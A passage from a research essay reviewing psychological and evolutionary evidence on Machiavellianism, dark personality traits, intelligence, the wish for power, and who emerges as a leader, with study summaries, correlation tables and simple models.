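Benedict had explained the rules aloud as well as in writing, and suspected that this had helped the low scorers. Eight more groups, all men, then played with written instructions only, and this time the high scorers won. In the spoken version, Benedict had said that partnerships depended on an agreement about how to share the points, while players who only read the rules had to work this out. Benedict also thought that the spoken introduction made the groups friendlier and more willing to object to underhanded tactics.

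This fits Christie and Geis's result about ambiguity. But Benedict added the second condition after seeing the first results, and only four of the original groups were all male, so the comparison is small. Benedict's students may also have differed from Christie and Geis's. Some split the prize money afterward, and one said that no prize could get him to compete.

One of Benedict's high scorers won a game without needing much insight. He had agreed to toss a coin for first place against a player who was late for work. He lost the toss and suggested making it the best of three. He kept losing and finding reasons to toss again until he won once, and that toss decided the game.

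Later studies have only partly replicated the early successes. *The effects of Machiavellianism and locus of control on bargaining behavior*, a dissertation on another three-person game, reports no effect on alliances or on how players wanted to divide the money. It compared 45 high scorers who believed outside forces controlled their lives with 45 low scorers who believed they controlled their own. Combining the two traits makes the result hard to interpret, because a sense of helplessness could cancel out an advantage from Machiavellianism.

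*Negotiating with Difficult Personalities and “Dark” Personality Traits*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes an experiment in which pairs of business students negotiated the sale of a family business. They could argue over the price and also look for terms that would leave both sides better off. Students with high psychopathy scores took a larger share but were worse at finding such terms, so they did about as well overall as everyone else. Machiavellianism and narcissism made no difference to the share students took.

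*The Light and Dark Side of Narcissism* (Ferrero, 2005) describes a short negotiation in which narcissists won more money, although they judged their partners' feelings less accurately and their partners rated them as less warm and trustworthy. Evidently people can bargain well without reading the other side well, at least when they won't have to deal with the same person again.

At work, people deal with each other repeatedly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, by O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, combined 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that employees who scored higher on Machiavellianism or psychopathy tended to perform somewhat worse in their jobs. The psychologist Tamás Bereczkei argues that Machiavellians are flexible strategists who plan for the long term. Some surely are, but if this were typical, it ought to show in job performance, because strategists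 have years at work to benefit from their planning. The laboratory evidence supports a narrower advantage, in short contests with unclear rules and opponents who don't push back.

### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

Biologists use the word "Machiavellian" differently from psychologists. Their Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is a theory about why monkeys, apes and humans evolved to be clever. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and Al Aïn and colleagues even describe Mach-IV as a measure of "Machiavellian Intelligence".

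In *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that apes need their intelligence to deal with each other. Apes do well on laboratory problems, yet finding food in the wild doesn't seem to require that much reasoning. Unlike a fruit tree, a rival changes its plans when an ape approaches, so an animal living in a group has to anticipate how others will respond. In each generation, the animals that did this better would leave more offspring. Their descendants would then face cleverer rivals and have to be better still at anticipating them.

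Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten gave the hypothesis its name with their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*. They collected cases in which primates appeared to deceive each other. In one, a young baboon watched an adult dig up a root, then screamed as if attacked. His mother chased the adult away, and he ate the root. The name makes the hypothesis sound nastier than it is, because the hypothesis also covers forming alliances, keeping friends and noticing cheats.

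Even if the hypothesis is correct, it doesn't predict that more intelligent people are more manipulative, because it explains how a whole species came to have a high level of ability. The correlation between intelligence and manipulativeness within a species could be positive, negative or zero. Predators probably made gazelles fast, but that doesn't mean the fastest gazelles are the most frightened. Similarly, competition may have given all humans brains that can plan a deception, but people can use the same ability to see through one, settle a quarrel or teach a child.

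Evolution may preserve differences in manipulativeness that are unrelated to intelligence. Wilson's *Machiavellianism* used the psychological literature to test evolutionary ideas about when manipulation is advantageous. In game-theory models, manipulators do best if they leave a group before the people they have exploited retaliate, so they need a supply of trusting strangers. If manipulators become common, people grow wary and manipulators lose some of their advantage. A population can therefore settle into a mix of manipulators and cooperators who are equally clever.

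The hypothesis has serious rivals. The main one is that finding food was harder than Humphrey supposed. Fruit ripens at different times in scattered places, so fruit eaters have more to remember than leaf eaters. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar had supported the social explanation by finding that primates in larger groups tend to have a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. But when DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared more than 140 primate species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), diet predicted brain size better than sociality did.

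Other researchers emphasize learning from others, which benefits animals that watch skilled companions and stay on good terms with them. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a mathematical model of the energy a brain uses and the benefits it brings. The model best reproduced human brain size with a mix of about 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals, the factor closest to everyday scheming, contributed little. This result counts against the Machiavellian hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because it depends on the model's assumptions about how skills bring benefits.

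### Intelligence as a multiplier

Intelligence could still make people with dark traits more dangerous. In their meta-analysis *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein found that cognitive ability and emotional intelligence both help predict how negotiations turn out. Intelligence presumably helps people negotiate whether or not they are honest.

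The near-zero average correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism doesn't settle this. Suppose *D* is a person's score on a dark trait and *I* is their intelligence, both in standard deviations from the average. A simple model of the harm they do is

$$H = aD + bI + cDI$$

The last term is the multiplier. If *c* is positive, a dark trait does more harm in someone more intelligent, even if *D* and *I* are unrelated. But intelligence may also reduce harm in general, for instance by giving people better ways to earn a living, which would make *b* negative. Extra intelligence would then increase harm only in people for whom *b* + *cD* is above zero. If *b* were −.10 and *c* were .05, those would be people more than two standard deviations above average on the dark trait, or about one in 44. For people between the average and that point, the multiplier would weaken but not reverse the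 protective effect of intelligence, and for people below the average it would strengthen that effect.

Some of the best evidence that skill strengthens the effect of people's motives comes from *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (Côté and colleagues, 2011), which tested how much people knew about managing emotions. More Machiavellian workers reported mistreating colleagues more, such as by embarrassing them in public, and this link was stronger in those who knew more about managing emotions. In a separate study, the same knowledge strengthened the link between caring about being moral and acting generously. Emotional skill seems to help people do whatever they already wanted to do. However, the workers described their own misconduct, and the most skillful manipulators may be the least likely to admit it.

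Two studies of psychopathy and crime found the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence amplified the effects of psychopathy. Heilbrun (1979), in *Psychopathy and Violent Crime*, found that psychopathic prisoners had more violent records if they were less intelligent. Beggs and Grace (2008), in *Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Recidivism in Child Molesters*, found that the men most likely to be convicted of another sexual offense combined relatively high psychopathy with low intelligence.

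Johansson and Kerr (2005), in *Psychopathy and Intelligence*, studied men convicted of violent crimes. The psychopaths were no more or less intelligent than the other men. More intelligent psychopaths had started violent crime earlier than less intelligent ones, while among the other men the more intelligent had started later. The model above allows this kind of reversal. But the studies measured different things, and starting earlier doesn't necessarily mean doing more harm.

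Empathy research also doesn't suggest that offenders are especially good at manipulating people. In a review cited by Duradoni and colleagues, offenders had less cognitive empathy than other people. The difference was 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for affective empathy. The paper cites this stronger link between cognitive empathy and offending while explaining how understanding others could help people manipulate them, but the direction of the link is evidence against that idea.

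All these results could mislead if clever offenders avoid conviction. Ishikawa and colleagues (2001) recruited psychopaths through temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles and compared those who had convictions with those who had committed crimes but had none (*Autonomic stress reactivity and executive functions in successful and unsuccessful criminal psychopaths from the community*). They report that the unconvicted group did better on a test of flexible thinking and reacted more strongly to stress. That group had only 13 people, and flexible thinking is only one part of intelligence. Their stronger stress reaction may also have made them more cautious.

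Larger studies of ordinary offenders have compared those the police catch with those they miss. Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and Delinquency*, found no difference in IQ between New Zealand adolescents whose offenses the police knew about and those who admitted similar offenses the police had missed. But Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz (2018), in *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal*, found that Americans with higher verbal scores were more likely to avoid arrest for their crimes. Neither study singled out people with dark traits. If the American result applies to them, studies of prisoners will miss some of the most capable psychopaths and underestimate the harm they do.

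## Intelligence and the wish for power

Someone can want to run an organization without wanting to deceive or exploit anyone in it, so the near-zero correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism doesn't settle whether more intelligent people want power more. Psychologists have far more data on dominance, the trait of asserting oneself and taking charge, than on the wish for power. Those data help answer the question only to the extent that dominance corresponds to the wish for power.

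### Dominance, assertiveness and ambition

Across 159 samples with 418,630 people, Stanek and Ones found an average correlation of .09 between dominance and general intelligence, or .11 after correcting for unreliable measures. Someone in the top half for intelligence therefore has about a 53.5% chance of being in the top half for dominance. A person with an IQ of 130 should be more dominant than about 59% of people.

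About 85% of those people came from Project Talent, a study that tested American high school students in 1960. One study of that size can sway an average, so Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, repeated their analyses without it. The correlation barely changed. In the remaining 158 samples, with 64,083 people, it was .08 before correction and .10 after.

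The spread changed much more. The 80% credibility interval was .06 to .16 with Project Talent. Without it, the interval is −.03 to .24, so the link no longer meets Stanek and Ones's standard for a generalizable finding. In about 15% of settings, more intelligent people would be slightly less dominant. A correlation of about .10 is still the best estimate for people in general.

Correlations are smaller for closely related traits and for narrower tests of reasoning. Each cell below shows the corrected correlation, then the number of samples and the number of people.

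| Trait | General intelligence | Fluid ability | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | .11 (159; 418,630) | .06 (83; 75,193) | .03 (201; 597,400) |
| Assertiveness | −.03 (11; 2,061) | .00 (41; 41,668) | −.05 (41; 18,885) |
| Ambition | .06 (78; 46,473) | −.04 (57; 52,023) | −.03 (65; 32,773) |

The assertiveness result is odd, because Stanek and Ones treat dominance as one component of assertiveness. Few samples contributed to the correlation with general intelligence, and questionnaires probably differ in what they emphasize. Ambition's correlation with general intelligence varies most between settings. Its credibility interval runs from −.16 to .29, so brighter people may be clearly more ambitious in some groups and less ambitious in others.

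Dominance correlates less with fluid ability and induction, which are both forms of reasoning, than with general intelligence as a whole. We would expect the opposite if dominance came from being good at working out how to get one's way. *Of Anchors & Sails* reports modest positive correlations between dominance and retrieval fluency, the ability to bring ideas or words to mind quickly. This would help someone speak up in a meeting, where the person who talks first often ends up in charge. The correlation may also arise because dominant people get more practice at talking.

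### Coercion, prestige and leadership

A link between intelligence and dominance is less sinister than it sounds, because dominance scales measure more than the wish to coerce others. In *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*, Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues (2019) divide the wish for power into three motives: to force others to do what one says, to win admiration and respect, and to take responsibility for a group and direct it. They call the first the dominance motive, but it is much narrower than the trait of dominance, so "coercive motive" is a less confusing name.

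*A study of distinct behavioural and cognitive correlates* (Suessenbach, 2017) distinguishes coercive people, admired people and leaders by why others comply with them. People give in to a coercive person against their will, do what an admired person asks because they want to, and follow a leader because it helps the group reach a shared goal.

To measure the motives, Suessenbach and colleagues started with 57 statements and kept ten for each motive, then used the best six in most of their analyses. The table gives an example statement for each motive and some of the correlations they found. The dominance scale in the second row comes from the Personality Research Form, which they describe as the oldest and most widely used questionnaire for power or dominance.

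| | Coercive motive | Prestige motive | Leadership motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "I enjoy bending others to my will" | "Success means being respected" | "I relish opportunities in which I can lead others" |
| Standard dominance scale | .47 | .39 | .89 |
| Verbal aggression | .54 | .14 | .21 |
| Anger | .35 | .07 | .01 |
| Helping others (self-reported) | .04 | .19 | .32 |
| Moral concern about harm | −.18 | .10 | −.07 |
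| Money given away after receiving none | −.17 | −.04 | −.08 |
| Rank at work, United States | −.05 | −.05 | .28 |
| Rank at work, United Kingdom | .17 | .12 | .47 |

The standard dominance scale is nearly the same thing as the leadership motive. Its correlation of .47 with the coercive motive arises mostly because people who want to lead are also somewhat more likely to want to coerce. Those two motives correlated .37 in the same sample. The correlation between the dominance scale and the coercive motive among people with equal leadership motives is

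$$\frac{.47 - .89 \times .37}{\sqrt{(1 - .89^2)(1 - .37^2)}} \approx .33$$

So the scale does measure some wish to coerce, but a high score is much better evidence that someone likes to be in charge than that they like to bully people. Stanek and Ones combined many dominance questionnaires, and some may have more items about coercion than this one. If most are similar to it, the correlation of .11 probably means that more intelligent people are slightly keener to lead, or more confident that they lead well. One of the leadership statements is "I make a good leader", and some people agree with it because they do lead well.

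In their large meta-analysis, Stanek and Ones found a correlation of .00 between general intelligence and a "lack of aggression" trait, from 37 samples with 23,318 people. Intelligence correlated negatively with a separate trait, grandiosity and intimidation. If intelligent people were more coercive, they should also be more aggressive, so neither result suggests that the dominance correlation comes from coercion, although nobody in these analyses measured the coercive motive directly.

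Suessenbach and colleagues also tested whether the motives predict behavior. They had 250 British adults play a dictator game, in which one player divides £3 and the other has to accept the division. Participants first divided the money and gave away £1.06 on average. They then received nothing from two fictitious partners. When they divided another £3 with someone new, they gave away £0.73 on average.

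In the second round, people with a stronger coercive motive gave less. Those who scored one standard deviation above average gave about 14 pence less than those with average scores. In the first round, the correlation was −.13, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that receiving nothing would strengthen the effect, but it didn't differ reliably between the two rounds. The prestige and leadership motives didn't predict giving in either round.

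The prestige motive mainly predicted what people said about morality. Among 939 people, those who wanted admiration expressed slightly more concern about all five topics on the questionnaire: harm, fairness, group loyalty, authority and purity. Suessenbach and colleagues then offered 550 British employees the chance to give some of their £1.20 payment to charity and have their names appear on a list of top donors. People with a stronger prestige motive were a little more likely to give, but the motive didn't predict how much they gave in total. The researchers suspect that such people do little more once they feel they have shown that they are moral.

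Of the three motives, only the leadership motive predicted rank at work once the researchers allowed for the overlap between them. They measured rank with eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone reported to the person. Because they asked about rank and motives at the same time, we can't tell whether wanting to lead helps people get promoted or being promoted makes them want to lead.

All three scales rely on self-report. Scores could range from 6 to 36, and in the first sample the average was 15 for the coercive motive, 22 for prestige and 21 for leadership. The lower coercive score may mean that few people want to coerce others, or that few are willing to admit it.

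### The implicit power motive

Some psychologists think people often don't know how much they want power. They distinguish an explicit motive, which people report on questionnaires, from an implicit one, which works outside awareness. *Implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Köllner, 2021) describes the implicit power motive as a capacity to enjoy having a physical, mental or emotional impact on other people. This is broader than enjoying giving orders, and it can show in offering help that nobody asked for.

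Researchers usually measure the wish for power with the Picture Story Exercise. Participants see four to eight pictures of social situations, such as a ship's captain talking to a passenger, and write a short imaginative story about each. Trained coders count the passages that express a wish to have an impact on others. A story in which the captain tries to persuade the passenger to smuggle a package would score higher on power than one in which he points out a lighthouse.

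Researchers used experiments to decide which themes to count. In the early 1970s, the psychologist David Winter had some people listen to charismatic speeches and others to neutral travel reports, then compared the stories they wrote afterward. Themes that appeared more often after the speeches were treated as signs of the power motive, and coders could then look for them in stories by people who had heard no speech.

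Coders usually agree well, with correlations above .75, but a person's scores are less stable over time. Scores from two sittings correlate .71 a day apart, .52 a month apart and .37 a year apart. Schultheiss and Köllner consider this stability acceptable, but it makes a single set of stories a noisy measure of someone's lasting motives.

The desire for power scored from people's stories is barely correlated with the desire for power they report on questionnaires. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 20 samples totaling 2,282 people and found a corrected correlation of .038, with a confidence interval from −.055 to .131. The correlations were .139 for the motive to achieve things and .116 for the motive to have close relationships.

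Measurement noise doesn't explain the disagreement. Köllner and Schultheiss based their correction mainly on how well coders agreed, which makes the stories look more reliable than they are. But the uncorrected correlation was only .026. If we instead use the stories' one-year stability of .37 and the paper's average reliability of about .75 for questionnaires, the corrected correlation is still only .05.

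Reluctance to admit wanting power may also contribute to the mismatch, but the other two motives are respectable and still show little agreement between questionnaires and stories. Schultheiss and colleagues also tried a questionnaire that used the same pictures and asked about the themes coders look for in the stories. Its scores agreed with those from an ordinary motive questionnaire, but not reliably with those from the stories. People's explicit and implicit power motives therefore seem to be largely separate, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

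Schultheiss and Köllner describe people with a strong implicit power motive as often clever in how they pursue influence. They tend to notice and identify facial expressions quickly, unlike people high in Machiavellianism. In one experiment, members of an oppressed minority who had a strong power motive spoke to members of the majority in a warm, engaging way instead of making demands, and their listeners remembered more of what they said. However, these findings concern social skill rather than scores on intelligence tests.

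The evidence on intelligence and the implicit power motive is limited. There seems to be no average correlation comparable to the one for dominance, and individual studies are usually too small to detect one. Most of the samples that Köllner and Schultheiss collected had 110 people or fewer. In a sample of 100, a correlation has to reach about .20 to be statistically significant, which is twice the correlation between intelligence and dominance.

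Writing stories also takes verbal skill. Fluent writers produce more text in the same time, and longer stories can contain more signs of any motive. Researchers usually adjust for length, but a good vocabulary could still make a wish for influence easier for coders to spot. If a study found that more intelligent people scored higher, researchers would have to rule out verbal skill as the explanation.

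Dominance scales provide the best evidence on the explicit motive. Suessenbach and colleagues found that the standard dominance scale correlates .83 with a modern questionnaire on the desire for power, so the two largely measure the same thing. The correlation of about .11 between dominance and intelligence is therefore a reasonable estimate for the explicit wish to lead. For the coercive and prestige motives, the closest evidence comes from related traits such as aggression and narcissism.

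### Why people want power

People can want power for its own sake or instrumentally, because it helps them get something else. A doctor may seek to run a clinic to change how it treats patients, and a shopkeeper may join the town council to stop it from closing the street. Questionnaires usually measure how much people want power, not why they want it.

In *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it*, Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Ren (2023) looked at fear of other people as a possible reason for wanting power. Someone who thinks everybody is selfish might want power as protection. In their first study, 688 psychology students in the Netherlands rated statements such as "It is safer to trust nobody" and answered questions about how much they wanted power. The correlation between cynicism and the power motive was .24.

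The students also rated how much they feared being exploited and how willing they were to exploit others. Cynicism correlated .49 with fear of being exploited and .35 with willingness to exploit others. Stavrova and colleagues conclude that cynical people want power more to avoid being exploited than to exploit others.

The study's own correlations suggest a different emphasis. The power motive correlated .39 with willingness to exploit and only .20 with fear of exploitation. If we treat both as steps between cynicism and the power motive, we can divide the .24 correlation between cynicism and the power motive into about .12 through willingness to exploit, .06 through fear, and .06 for everything else. So although cynical students were more fearful than exploitative, their willingness to exploit explains about twice as much of their greater wish for power. This calculation assumes that cynicism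 comes first, which a survey taken at one time can't show.

In a second study, of working adults, cynical people scored higher on the coercive motive but not on prestige or leadership. They seem to want to be able to make people comply more than they want to be in charge in general. In two further studies, they were also less likely than others to become leaders.

More intelligent people tend to be less suspicious, so they should have slightly less reason to want power as a defense. Stanek and Ones report a corrected correlation of −.17 between general intelligence and suspiciousness, from 36 samples with 11,119 people. The credibility interval runs from −.31 to −.03, so this finding does meet their standard. But the effect on the wish for power must be tiny. If suspiciousness is related to the power motive as strongly as cynicism is, this would lower the correlation between intelligence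 and the power motive by only about .04.

People also want power so that others can't control them. Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016) examined this in *To have control over or to be free from others?*, a set of nine studies. People who experienced power as independence wanted more of it, while experiencing it as influence over others made no difference. Gaining independence reduced people's desire for power, but gaining influence did not.

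Intelligence could strengthen or weaken this reason for wanting power. Someone with scarce skills can often get independence without a high position, for example by working alone or choosing between employers. But an intelligent person may notice more ways in which a boss's decisions limit them. The small positive correlation between intelligence and dominance could be the net result of several such opposing influences.

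A third reason concerns the desire for respect. In their 2025 studies of status aspirations, Mahadevan and Jordan found that people high in Machiavellianism wanted respect more than others did. This desire is close to the prestige motive, which Suessenbach and colleagues found correlates .56 with fear of losing one's reputation and .58 with the self-promoting side of narcissism. Intelligence has almost no correlation with Machiavellianism or narcissism, so there is little reason to expect a strong link between intelligence and the prestige motive.

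### Preference for group hierarchy

Social dominance orientation is the view that some groups in society should rank above others. Its name makes it easy to confuse with personal dominance. A retired man with no wish to run anything may think his nation or class should rank above others, and an ambitious union leader may want power to make society more equal.

Social dominance orientation is related to the wish for power, but mainly to its coercive form. Suessenbach and colleagues found that it correlates .34 with the coercive motive, .15 with the leadership motive and .05 with the prestige motive. When they controlled for the overlap between motives, only the coercive motive still predicted it.

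More intelligent people probably favor group hierarchy somewhat less. Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues (2015), in *The association of cognitive ability with right-wing ideological attitudes and prejudice*, combined 67 studies with 84,017 people. They found an average correlation of −.20 between cognitive ability and a group of attitudes that includes social dominance orientation, authoritarianism and conservatism. The correlation with prejudice was −.19.

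The figure for social dominance orientation alone is probably closer to zero, because the strongest correlations were for authoritarianism and ethnocentrism, the belief that one's own group is superior. Education may also explain part of the link, since people with higher test scores tend to stay in school longer and schooling can change political attitudes. But the correlation is in the opposite direction from the one with dominance, so people with higher scores seem slightly more ready to take charge but slightly less keen to keep other groups down.

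### Testosterone

Meta-analytic evidence links testosterone only weakly to human aggression. It doesn't support the sharp contrast people sometimes draw when they say that the wish to dominate depends on testosterone and not on intelligence. *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* (2020), by Geniole, Bird and colleagues, reports an average correlation of .054 between people's ordinary testosterone levels and aggression. The correlation was .071 in men and practically zero in women. In experiments that gave people testosterone, the average effect on aggression was about as small and not statistically significant.

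The uncorrected correlation between intelligence and dominance is larger, at .09. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because aggression is only one way of dominating people and a hormone level from a single sample of saliva or blood is a noisy measure. But anyone who considers .09 negligible should also consider .054 negligible.

Testosterone may affect how much people care about rank more than it affects how aggressive they are. Suessenbach and colleagues cite experiments in which it increased both hostile and cooperative behavior. In one, by Eisenegger and colleagues (2010), women who received testosterone made fairer offers in a bargaining game. Women who believed they had received it made less fair offers, whether or not they had. Suessenbach and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that extra testosterone leads people to pursue whichever kind of rank they already want, so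 someone who wants admiration might become more generous.

Sex differences are another reason to doubt that testosterone explains much of the wish for power. Men typically have at least ten times as much testosterone as women, so if it were the main cause, men should want power much more. Men scored higher on the coercive motive in two of Suessenbach and colleagues' samples, by about 0.55 and 0.23 standard deviations. But among the American and British employees, men and women had similar leadership motives. Schultheiss and Köllner report that meta-analysis has found no sex difference in the implicit power motive.

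They do cite studies linking the implicit power motive to the relative lengths of the index and ring fingers, which some researchers use as a sign of hormone exposure before birth. This evidence is indirect because finger lengths are a disputed guide to prenatal hormones. Even if the link is real, it concerns hormones in the womb, not the testosterone that circulates in adults.

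## Intelligence, dominance and who gains power

People who want power don't always get it. Cynics, for example, seek it but seldom become leaders. Some people also become leaders without much wanting to. So we can't infer from the small correlation between intelligence and the wish to lead whether intelligent people become leaders more often than others.

### Tested and perceived intelligence

More intelligent people are more likely to be leaders, but only moderately. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples and found an average correlation of .21 between intelligence and leadership after correcting for unreliable measures. Also correcting for range restriction raised it to .27. With that correlation, someone in the top half for intelligence has about a 59% chance of being in the top half for leadership. They concluded that the link was considerably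 weaker than psychologists had thought.

The correlation was stronger when other people judged someone's intelligence than when a test measured it. Most people expect leaders to be clever, so they may credit someone with intelligence just because that person has taken charge, a problem that tests avoid. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, report that the meta-analysis found a correlation of .17 between tested intelligence and ratings of leaders' performance.

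Ratings of leaders may understate what intelligence contributes. Bergner (2020), in *Being Smart Is Not Enough*, notes that tested intelligence correlates more strongly with objective results, such as a team's measured performance, than with opinions of the leader. Among 123 business leaders Bergner tested, the more intelligent earned more and were more likely to have reached the top level, but their supervisors rated them only slightly better. Personality traits also helped predict a leader's level, adding about as much to the prediction as a separate trait that correlated .28 with level.

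A stronger wish to lead can explain only a little of the link between intelligence and leadership. Intelligence correlates about .11 with dominance, and Suessenbach and colleagues found correlations of .28 and .47 between the leadership motive and rank at work. Multiplying .11 by each of these gives .03 to .05, far short of the .21 correlation between intelligence and leadership. Most of intelligent people's advantage must come from something else, such as doing the work well or having more education.

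### Groups without an appointed leader

Studying established leaders is a poor way to learn how people gain influence, because holding a position may have changed them. Psychologists therefore put strangers together without appointing a leader and watch who takes over. Prüfer (2019), in *Emergence of Leadership*, did this with groups of four students, 392 in the first study and 380 in the second.

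The first groups answered 15 estimation questions, such as how tall a person in a photograph was. Anyone who wanted to answer raised a hand, walked to the screen, proposed an answer and explained it. The other three held up green or red cards, and the group adopted the answer if at least two cards were green. Groups earned €1 for adopting a correct answer and €0.25 for rejecting a wrong one. In the second study, the students answered 12 questions about surviving in the wilderness and could discuss each proposal before voting.

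This design separates taking the lead from being followed. The table shows average correlations across the two studies. The last column shows how each trait correlated with intelligence.

| Trait | Making proposals | Having them accepted | Group's impression of the person as a leader | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | .14 | .13 | .18 | |
| Extraversion | .13 | −.03 | .31 | −.11 |
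| Confidence in own ability at the task | .23 | .02 | .25 | .08 |
| Dominance | .17 | .01 | .34 | −.02 |
| Leadership motive | .17 | .01 | .35 | .03 |
| Coercive motive | .11 | −.02 | .17 | .03 |
| Prestige motive | .06 | −.02 | .08 | .04 |
| Implicit power motive | .00 | .00 | −.02 | −.02 |

Extraverted and confident students made more proposals, but other students were no more likely to accept them. Intelligence was the only trait in the table that correlated with both making proposals and having them accepted. When Prüfer analyzed all the traits together, intelligence, extraversion and confidence still predicted who made proposals, while dominance and the power motives did not improve the prediction. Testosterone in the students' saliva didn't improve it either.

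The effects were small. A student one standard deviation more intelligent than the rest of the group took the lead on about 28% of the questions, compared with an equal share of 25%. Groups may also have followed intelligent members simply because those members were right. Prüfer had chosen questions whose correct answers were hard to recognize, but in pretests most people still accepted the correct answer to about a third of them.

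Students who scored higher on dominance were more likely to be seen as leaders by the others (r = .34), but the group was no more likely to adopt their answers. Asking students only who had led the group would not have revealed this difference.

The last column also gives direct correlations between intelligence and the separate motives for power, which the large meta-analyses lack. All of them are close to zero, including the one for the coercive motive. With more than 750 students, the margin of error is about .07 in either direction, so a correlation above .10 with the coercive motive is unlikely in this population. Range restriction among students may have shrunk any true correlation somewhat.

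### Leaders who are too clever for their group

In 1985, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that being more intelligent than the group helps a leader only up to a point. Followers struggle to understand a leader much more intelligent than they are, who may also seem remote. But a leader of only average intelligence has many cleverer rivals ready to find fault.

Simonton turned this into a model. Let *z* be the leader's distance above the group's average intelligence, in standard deviations, and let Φ(*z*) be the share of the group below that point. The leader can persuade members who are less intelligent, but by no more than one standard deviation. Members who are more intelligent become critics. The leader's potential influence is the first share minus the second:

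$$\text{influence} = [\Phi(z) - \Phi(z-1)] - [1 - \Phi(z)]$$

For a leader of average intelligence, this is −.16, because half the group are potential critics. It peaks at .19 when *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.19 standard deviations above the group average. At three standard deviations it falls to .02, because hardly anyone can understand the leader.

Antonakis and colleagues tested the model on mid-level leaders in private companies, mostly in Europe. They studied 379 leaders but had intelligence scores for only 171, whose average IQ was about 111. About eight subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated each leader on qualities such as inspiring people, setting a strategy and helping others do their work. The researchers assumed that the leaders' staff had an average IQ of 106, so the best IQ for a leader should be about 18 points higher, or 124.

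Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. Chance could explain the difference between this result and the prediction. The curve appeared for eight of the ten kinds of good leadership. It is symmetrical around its peak, so leaders with IQs of 110 and 130 have the same expected rating if their other traits are similar. The researchers had also expected bad leadership, such as avoiding decisions, to be least common among leaders at the ideal IQ, but found no such pattern.

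The evidence that leaders' ratings rise with IQ is stronger than the evidence that they fall at high IQs. The scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests that only about 40 of the 171 leaders had IQs above 120 and about ten had IQs above 130. The statistical method also fits a parabola, which must fall after its peak, so ratings that only leveled off could look like a decline.

Even if the decline is real, it concerns how people rate leaders who already have the job, so it wouldn't show that high intelligence keeps people from becoming leaders. Antonakis and colleagues cite research in which people in the top 1% for intelligence were overrepresented among the heads of the largest American companies. They also describe Simonton's work on American presidents, whose estimated intelligence correlated .55 with historians' ratings of their performance. The brightest presidents had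 won office by the narrowest margins, so voters apparently didn't reward intelligence.

### Fear and respect

Intelligence should matter more for some ways of gaining rank than for others. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that humans reach high rank by two routes. One is coercion, which works through fear. An employer who can dismiss people gets obedience even from those who despise him. The other is prestige, which people freely grant to someone whose skill or knowledge they respect. They listen to a good hunter or surgeon partly because they hope to learn something.

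Coercion is much older than prestige, since other primates also gain rank by threatening and fighting. Henrich and Gil-White think prestige developed because humans depend heavily on learning from each other. Copying a skilled person saves years of trial and error, so people benefit from staying close to those with skill and deferring to them. The same person can use both routes, as a teacher may frighten one pupil and impress another.

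In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) tested whether both routes work within the same group. They divided 191 Canadian students into 36 same-sex groups of strangers. Each student imagined a crash landing on the moon and privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by usefulness for survival. The groups then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, and each member would get a $5 bonus if it scored well.

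Afterward, the students rated each other on statements such as "I am afraid of him/her" and "I respect and admire him/her". To measure actual influence, the researchers compared each student's private ranking with the group's final one. A close match suggested that the student had persuaded the others.

| Measure | Correlation with coercion | Correlation with prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as the group saw it | .68 | .57 |
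| Influence, as outside observers saw it | .57 | .38 |
| Actual influence on the decision | .17 | .17 |
| Likability, as the group saw it | −.06 | .73 |

Coercion and prestige were unrelated to each other (.01), and both correlated with influence. But the large correlations are with how influential people seemed, and people who talk loudly or confidently may seem more influential than they are. Both correlations fall to .17 when influence is measured by the decision itself. Even these figures may not reflect persuasion, because someone whose private ranking was already close to everyone else's would score high without persuading anybody.

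There may also have been little coercion. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average coercion score was 2.3, and a student two standard deviations above average would have scored only 4.0, the middle of the scale. Strangers in a 20-minute exercise can't fire or seriously threaten each other. The experiment therefore shows that pushy people can influence a group, but it is weaker evidence of what real intimidation achieves.

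Cheng and colleagues didn't test intelligence, but it probably contributes mainly to prestige. Prestige depends on having skills or knowledge that others value, and intelligent people acquire both more easily. The students in Prüfer's study could reject any proposal without penalty, and they accepted more of those from intelligent members. Coercion depends more on strength, money or control over someone's job. Intelligence can help a bully find out what a victim fears, but Stanek and Ones found that more intelligent people are no more aggressive than others.

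People who overrate their own ability seem more willing to seek leadership. In an experiment in *Overconfidence and the Pursuit of High-Status Positions* (Mayoral, Ronay and Oostrom, 2024), 155 American online workers took a general knowledge test and could then apply to lead a small team for double pay. Applicants had to take another half hour of tests, with a 5% chance of selection and no pay if they failed. Overconfident people were more willing to apply. In later studies, they also preferred coercion to prestige.

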